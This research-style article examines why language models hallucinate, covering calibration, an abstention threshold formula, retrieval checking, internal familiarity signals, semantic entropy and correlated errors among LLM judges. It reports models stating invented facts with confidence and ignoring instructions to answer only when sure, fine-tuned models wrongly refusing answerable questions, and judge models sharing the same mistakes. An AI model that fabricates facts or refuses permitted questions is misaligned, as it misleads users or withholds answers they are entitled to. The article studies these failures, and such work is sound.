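# Separating pattern confidence from evidence confidence in language model outputs: verification, retrieval checks and rewarding abstention

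## Two kinds of confidence and the rule for when to abstain

Many people now use large language models, programs that generate text, to look up facts. A model can answer a question from its weights, the numerical settings learned in training, or it can first read a document that states the answer. The wording of the reply seldom shows which source the model used.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT gave a title and dated the work to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek gave another title with Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave a third with MIT and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. A model with *Why Language Models Hallucinate* open, where the correct year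 is printed, would answer 2001 and sound just as assured as the other three.

*Pattern confidence* is how sure a model is based on what it learned in training, including mere familiarity with a name or phrasing. *Evidence confidence* is how sure one may be of a claim because a person or program has checked it against a source outside the model's memory. Neither term is standard, and researchers mostly write about familiarity, parametric knowledge and groundedness, which divide the subject a little differently. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines "epistemic familiarity" as the likelihood that a model met related claims or entities in training, which describes exposure rather than confidence. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, separately scores what a model recalls, what it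 finds with a search tool, and how closely its answers follow a given document.

### From training text to an answer

During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next in a very large body of text. As a by-product, the model acquires parametric memory, which is whatever it can later recall without looking anything up. It is usually right about facts that recur in the text, such as Einstein's birthday, but it may get a birthday wrong if the date appeared only once, in an obituary. It can still produce a date when asked, because it has learned what a birthday looks like.

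A plausible, confidently stated falsehood of this kind is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the hallucination rate of base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, in a simplified case where the facts follow no pattern. The rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that occurred exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

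A model can avoid hallucinating in two ways. One is to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and abstained on everything else. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* notes that some real questions have no obtainable answer, whatever the size of the model, so some abstention will always be necessary. But models do not reliably abstain when asked to. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

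The other option is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input before or while it answers. Retrieval makes evidence confidence possible but does not guarantee it, because the model may still answer from parametric memory even when the right page is in its input.

### How far each kind of confidence tracks truth

Pattern confidence is useful. The usual measure of it is calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, just as it rains on 70% of the days for which a good forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain.

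Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even the small ones. They propose that this calibration comes from the training objective. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answers but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions. That adjustment is easy to learn, so pretraining should already have made it.

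This good calibration is easily lost. In the same experiments, many models further trained to follow instructions were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Base models also became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Most people use models that have had this further training, so we can't assume the base-model result applies to the models they use.

Familiarity, one ingredient of pattern confidence, also has a mixed record. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a familiarity signal read from a model's internal activity helps predict its errors, even after allowing for the entity's popularity. But *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy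 fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. When the right answer was "None of the Above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether an estimator can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions on which half of all answers were correct, and evaluated an estimator that always output 0.5. Its calibration error was zero. Its AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates two groups (here right and wrong answers), was 0.50, no better than chance. This estimator is useless for deciding when to abstain because it gives every question the same confidence.

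Evidence confidence also fails in other ways, most plainly when the source is false. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, gave seven models claims from fact-checking collections, along with evidence they had altered to contradict the truth. Among claims that a model had judged correctly on every run without evidence, the altered text overturned 28% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3, the most resistant model, and 70% for Llama3-8B, the least resistant. A checker that follows a false document has read it faithfully, so these reversals can hardly all be called reading errors. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness to the supplied text from correctness about the world.

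The checker can also misjudge whether a good source supports a claim. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two automatic checkers from different model families judged whether sources supported 9,226 cited claims. One found support for 51% of the claims and the other for 52%, but they agreed on only 74.9% of individual claims. At least one checker was therefore wrong on each of the remaining claims, roughly a quarter of the total.

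### The abstention rule

How sure must a model be before it should answer? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering pays when this exceeds the 0 points for abstaining:

p − L(1 − p) > 0
p(1 + L) > L
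p > L/(1 + L).

The quantity on the right is the correctness threshold, t. The last column below applies the rule to a model with an 80% chance of being right.

| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score for answering at p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.00 |

With no penalty the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". With a penalty of 9, an answer with an 80% chance of being right, which was above the threshold in the first three rows, loses points on average. Kalai and colleagues, who propose printing the threshold in test instructions, start from the threshold and calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t).

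Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern recognition system, which sorts inputs into classes, should reject a doubtful input, meaning decline to classify it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in its modern form, where an error costs 1, a correct classification costs nothing and a rejection costs c. The system should reject when the probability of its most likely class is at most 1 − c.

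The two versions give the same threshold when put on the same scale. Compared with a right answer, an abstention in the points scheme loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L. Dividing both losses by 1 + L gives an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c = 1/(1 + L), so 1 − c = L/(1 + L), which is the same threshold t. The rule also extends to errors that differ in seriousness. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the system abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining, and can do either when the two are equal.

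All of this assumes that p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of Chow's rule on satellite-style classification problems, shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates contain errors. An overconfident model will answer too often even if it applies the formula perfectly.

### What a check adds

A check against a source changes p, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In an example with invented numbers, a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.80 from memory, and a checker then compares the claim with a source. The checker finds support for 90% of true claims and, through misreading or bad sources, for 20% of false ones.

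Among 1,000 such claims, 800 would be true and 200 false. The checker would mark 720 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones as supported, so a supported claim would be true with probability 720/760, or about 0.95. Of the 240 unsupported claims, 80 would be true, so the probability for those drops to 80/240, or about 0.33.

Now suppose the checker is biased towards claims the model already rates as likely, so it marks 60% of the false claims as supported. It still marks 720 true claims as supported, but now also 120 false ones. Support then raises the probability that a claim is true only to 720/840, or about 0.86. With a penalty of 9 and a threshold of 0.9, the decisions are as follows.

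| Basis for the answer | Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.80 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| Support from the first checker | 0.95 | +0.47 | Answer |
| No support from the first checker | 0.33 | −5.67 | Abstain |
| Support from the leaning checker | 0.86 | −0.43 | Abstain |

The two checkers recognise true claims equally well and differ only in how often they approve the model's mistakes. That difference decides whether the model should answer. A check adds confidence only to the extent that its errors are independent of the model's. The formula should therefore use the checker's error rate on falsehoods that this model rates as likely to be true, rather than on randomly chosen ones. A checker with similar training may accept the same falsehoods.

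The leaning checker is plausible. Sun and colleagues also gave their seven models accurate evidence on claims that the models had misjudged on every run without it. The models corrected only 25% to 44% of those verdicts, depending on the model. Wavering errors were easier to correct. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of them, compared with 41% of its confident ones. The exact rates may not hold for current systems, because most of the seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and within the Llama 3 family the largest version balanced memory and evidence much better than the smaller ones.

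Having a different model check an answer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. When a model acting as judge shares the mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers.

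Using a model from a different developer seems to make errors only slightly more independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on errors, but only by about two percentage points on that leaderboard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Adding more judges has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. A checker needs the same skill to compare a claim with a source. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of effectively independent votes among k judges is k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation), which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, for these nine.

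When all nine judges agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have done so 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators themselves disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are debatable. Still, the full panel scored 72.0%, barely better than its best single member at 71.8%.

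## Familiar names: how a model decides that it knows something

A model's internal activity differs depending on whether a name in the question was common in its training text. Researchers can detect this difference before the model starts to answer. This difference is a form of pattern confidence because it comes entirely from training, and it helps determine whether the model answers or abstains.

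The most detailed account is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku handles questions about people. They did this using features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to concepts people would recognise, such as "Texas" or "capital city". To find features, they trained a more readable stand-in for part of Haiku, made of 30 million features, and labelled the relevant ones by looking at the texts that activate them. They then mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others, and tested the map by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself.

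### "Can't answer" as the default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball". Haiku had no information about a Michael Batkin, but sentences like this usually end with a sport, so any sport was a reasonable continuation. When they asked the same thing in an ordinary assistant conversation, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

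The mechanism behind the second reply has four steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any assistant conversation switch on a group of "can't answer" features. Abstaining is therefore the starting point.
2. A name in the question switches on "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. This also happens by default, whoever the name belongs to.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that particular person switch on "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the groups from the first two steps.
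4. With "can't answer" suppressed, the features that favour a particular answer win, and the model gives it.

For Michael Jordan, all four steps happen and Haiku answers "Basketball". For Michael Batkin, the third step doesn't happen. Features related to sport still push Haiku towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If this account is right, changing the third step should change the reply. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku abstain about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity.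 Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit can produce a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper. In the Karpathy question, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too.

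Recognising the name was enough to switch off Haiku's abstention, although the model could not recall a paper. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on how familiar the name is. The Karpathy case favours the second reading, at least for this model. But it is a single case, and the study describes selected successes, since the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

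### Known and unknown entities in other models

Four months earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had found a similar signal in open models, mainly two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

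At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions in the space of these states that were active for known entities and inactive for unknown ones, or the reverse. To find a known-entity direction, they scored each candidate by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. For example, a direction active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They scored each direction separately on the four types of entity and kept the one whose lowest score was highest. They chose the unknown-entity direction the same way, with the subtraction reversed. Both directions worked for all four types. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated the known-entity direction and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-entity one.

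Next they steered the model, meaning that they added a multiple of a direction d to the internal state x while the model was running:

x_new = x + αd.

With the unknown-entity direction added, the chat version of the smaller model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. (Refusing here means abstaining for lack of knowledge, not declining a harmful request.) The same direction made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

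Attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, is part of the explanation. Some parts of the network move facts from the position of the name to the point where the answer begins. The unknown-entity direction reduced how much these parts attended to the name, even when the name was familiar. The directions also came from the base model, before any training to act as an assistant. This suggests that the later training taught the model to refuse based on a recognition signal it already had.

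It was easier to detect whether a model recognised an entity than whether it was about to make a mistake. In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature in a Gemma chat model that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was active on texts about uncertain or undisclosed information, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.73.

### The Bielik study

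Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. The study used four models from the Bielik family, which is built mainly for Polish, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights. Each model answered 504 questions, covering 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented entities in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names were plausible Polish in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". The questions took the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", with "What is X?" for cities.

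Brzezinka recorded each model's activity at the last token of the question (a token is a word or part of a word), before the answer began. The idea was that recalling something familiar might concentrate activity in fewer neurons. If a_i is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²,

and one measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p_i². It equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/4 if four neurons share it equally. A second measure was the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. Neither measure needs training examples. For comparison, Brzezinka also trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activity to tell famous names from invented ones.

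The better of the two measures separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every model size, and the probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. These figures come from each model's best layer, or processing stage, and picking the best of many layers inflates a score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection, one shuffle in twenty still scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.72 on the activity measures. The real results are far above that range, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

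The oddness of the invented names can't explain the result, because famous and obscure athletes, all of them real, were just as easy to separate, at 0.97 to 1.00. The invented names did have some effect. The activity measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, and the two groups should have been indistinguishable if the signal measured only familiarity.

Brzezinka also tested whether the models' answers about athletes were true. Each model answered every question five times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers about famous athletes by a strict and a lenient standard. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. The strict standard required an answer to be factually correct, while the lenient one tolerated omissions and cut-off sentences but still penalised significant invented achievements.

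| Model | Famous vs invented athletes, activity measure (AUROC) | Same, trained probe (AUROC) | Fully correct of 42, strict | Fully correct of 42, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet none of its answers about famous athletes were fully correct under the strict judge. Small models mostly failed by identifying the athlete correctly and then adding false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are somewhat too harsh, because Brzezinka limited answers to 64 tokens and the judge could fail an answer for being cut off. But the lenient counts show the same steep rise with model size, while the familiarity scores hardly change.

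Familiarity mostly didn't predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. In the eight comparisons with enough right and wrong cases, the activity measures scored between 0.68 and 0.78, which is close to what shuffled labels can produce. The probe ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 with no consistent pattern. Semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers to the same question, scored up to 0.87 at predicting correctness, but that was over all 126 athlete names, not just the famous ones.

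The four models also almost never abstained. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about people who were obscure or did not exist. Another model checked every answer and found 2 refusals, both from the 11B model, and 1 hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstaining, but it did not rule it out. Given the same questions, Gemma-4-12B, a Google model of about the same size as the largest Bielik, refused all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

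The study has several weaknesses. It has a single author and mainly covers one model family, with two Gemma 4 models as a small control. The results on correctness and refusal concern only athletes, so the gap between familiarity and correctness may differ in other domains. Claude models did all the judging and could share a blind spot about Polish sport. The flat familiarity scores don't show that familiarity stops improving with size, because the contrast between famous and invented names was so easy that even the smallest model scored near the maximum.

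### Wrong facts about familiar subjects

Work on other models supports the central finding. Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied errors in Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open models, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model answer questions about him when the right answer is Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there.

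Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had used something it had learned about the subject. They called the remaining errors, which were closer to blind guesses, unassociated.

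In Llama, the detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Associated errors are bound to resemble correct answers somewhat, because the sorting selects errors that depend heavily on the name. However, the two also looked alike in parts of the network that the sorting had not used. The internal activity seems to show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it does both when it answers correctly and when it makes an associated error.

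This matters most for well-known subjects. For the least popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly a third of the errors were associated errors, which are hard to detect.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also wrongly refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%. A model that learns to abstain when a subject is unfamiliar will therefore still make many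 of its mistakes about familiar subjects.

### From familiarity to refusal

Brzezinka's companion study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extends the work to twelve models from four families and 1,440 Polish entities. Of these entities, 1,200 are real and span ten equal bands of Wikipedia page views, from obscure to famous. In Bielik and PLLuM, both Polish model families, the familiarity score rose with popularity, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the multilingual families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation never exceeded 0.11.

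Exposure to Polish text seems to explain the difference better than size does. PLLuM's developers continued training existing models on Polish. In the two cases where Brzezinka could compare a model before and after this training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36.

Brzezinka also tested whether familiarity can control refusal, using Gemma-4-12B and the athletes from the Bielik study. Subtracting the model's average activity for obscure and invented athletes from its average for famous ones gave a single "familiarity" direction. Moving the model's state against this direction raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving it the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies for them. Random directions of equal size never produced a refusal, and only garbled the text at the strengths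 where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

This shows that the direction can change refusals, but it does not prove that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. Brzezinka derived and tested the direction on the same athletes, and applied it throughout the answer, whereas the model could normally decide to refuse before the first word.

A second direction, taken from the difference between refused and answered questions, was almost perpendicular to the first. Moving against it halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes, to 36%, so the model's tendency to refuse can change without its familiarity signal being directly altered.

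*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later looked more closely at how the choice between answering and abstaining builds up. The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on a mix of answerable questions and questions that either have no answer or come with a text that leaves the answer out. Just before a model writes, it assigns a score to every possible first token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as the opening of "Don't know". A difference of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

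On average, the outcome still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering mostly acted earlier, while those that favour abstaining acted late and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. This is nearly the opposite of Haiku, where abstaining is the default and familiarity has to overcome it. The two findings need not conflict, since they come from different models and methods. Nguyen and colleagues also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy.

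They also showed that the models made poor use of their internal signals. A small classifier that read the activity of the relevant parts of the models was right about whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own leaning. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The classifier added no knowledge about the questions' subjects and changed only how the signals were turned into a decision.

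That rule can depend on things unrelated to what a model has learned. In the companion study, Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models gave 1,600 answers each and never refused, although a probe could distinguish real from invented entities in all three with an AUROC of at least 0.86. A signal of familiarity, a signal of correctness and a policy of abstaining are therefore separate, and a model can have the first without the other two.

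## Repeated sampling: what agreement between answers shows

Asking a model the same question several times is a way to measure its pattern confidence without seeing its internal activity. Models pick each token partly at random, so their answers can differ between attempts. If a model gives the same answer every time, its training strongly favours that answer, but if the answer keeps changing, the model is probably guessing.

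Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

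### How semantic entropy works

The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the study, sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
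3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.
4. The system abstains if the entropy is above a chosen cutoff.

The third step describes the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The standard version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, but the two perform about equally well.

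Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and eight of its ten answers are 1932 and two are 1934. The entropy is

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50.

For another bridge, the ten answers name four different years and split 3/3/2/2:

H = −(2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.37.

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. With a cutoff of 1.0, the system would answer 1932 for the first bridge and abstain on the second.

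The threshold t = L/(1 + L) applies to the probability that an answer is right, so it can't serve directly as a cutoff for entropy. A developer must first measure how often answers at each level of entropy are correct. If answers with an entropy near 0.5 are right 85% of the time, the system should give them when the penalty L is 3 (threshold 0.75) but not when it is 9 (threshold 0.9).

The grouping step can also cause mistakes. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put these compatible answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

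### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, each with 7 to 70 billion weights. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some of the collections include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

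They compared semantic entropy with three other ways to predict which answers were wrong:

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers across meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own rating of its answer, after seeing the alternatives it sampled | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread across exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

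Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and it needed no training examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in stronger models.

Semantic entropy has since become a standard baseline, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it as ready to serve as a safety gate in clinical workflows, which is too optimistic if the gate is the only check.

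### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover consistent errors learned from training data. If a model has learned a common misconception well, all ten answers will repeat it and the entropy will be zero, so agreement shows only that the model's answer is stable.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four models on trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Semantic entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance.

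Methods based on agreement almost inevitably score low on self-consistent errors, because these are defined as errors on which the samples agree. But methods that do not use agreement also did worse on them. A probe trained on the models' internal activity and tested on the same kind of questions scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling therefore seems likely to catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

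The number of such errors depends on the model and the questions. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one of the collections used in the 2024 study. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This could expose errors where the model is somewhat uncertain, but probably not falsehoods it has learned firmly.

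A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer, and combined a probe of that model's activity with the original probe. This raised the range of detection scores for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

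This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that two models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the second model answered correctly, and the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a few options.

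Long answers add another difficulty because a model's earlier mistakes influence what it writes next. If a biography gives the wrong university, for instance, the model may then name that university's city with high confidence. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used a web check to identify unsupported claims, then compared the first claim in each run of consecutive unsupported claims with the ones that followed it. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, which were also nearly four times as numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858). Low entropy in the middle of a long answer may therefore only mean that a claim fits an earlier mistake.

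### How consistent current models are

Most of the models in these studies are small or old, but current ones still give inconsistent answers to easy questions. Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to test this consistency. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities. According to the post, the exam measures whether models can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

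In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 92.4% of the question families correctly on every attempt, so it failed at least once on about one family in thirteen. When a single correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

The gap suggests that most of the best model's failures were on questions it could also answer correctly. Repeated sampling could catch such errors because the answers vary. It would still miss cases where the model always answers the original question correctly and always gets one variation wrong. The exam also provides little evidence about learned falsehoods, since its questions are meant to be easy and many do not require recalling facts.

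### Agreement compared with familiarity

Agreement between answers measures more than how familiar a name is. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka computed semantic entropy from five answers about each of the 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes. The first two columns of figures below show how well semantic entropy separated the groups, and the last two show its average value.

| Model | Famous vs invented (AUROC) | Right vs wrong answers (AUROC) | Average entropy, famous | Average entropy, invented |
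|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.78 | – | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| 4.5B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 11B | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

(The smallest model has no score for right and wrong answers because it got no athlete fully right.)

Semantic entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below the 0.95 to 0.98 that the activity measures reached on the same names. But unlike those measures, it reflected the larger models' better knowledge. The largest model's average entropy for famous athletes was less than a third of the smallest model's.

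The scores for right and wrong answers are weaker evidence than they look because they cover all 126 athletes. Part of the score may come from distinguishing famous names from the rest, which a familiarity signal could also do. Showing how much agreement adds would require a comparison within the famous group, which Brzezinka does not report for semantic entropy. Brzezinka also notes that the larger models became more consistent about famous athletes even when the consistent answer contained an invented detail.

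### Confidence that drives abstention

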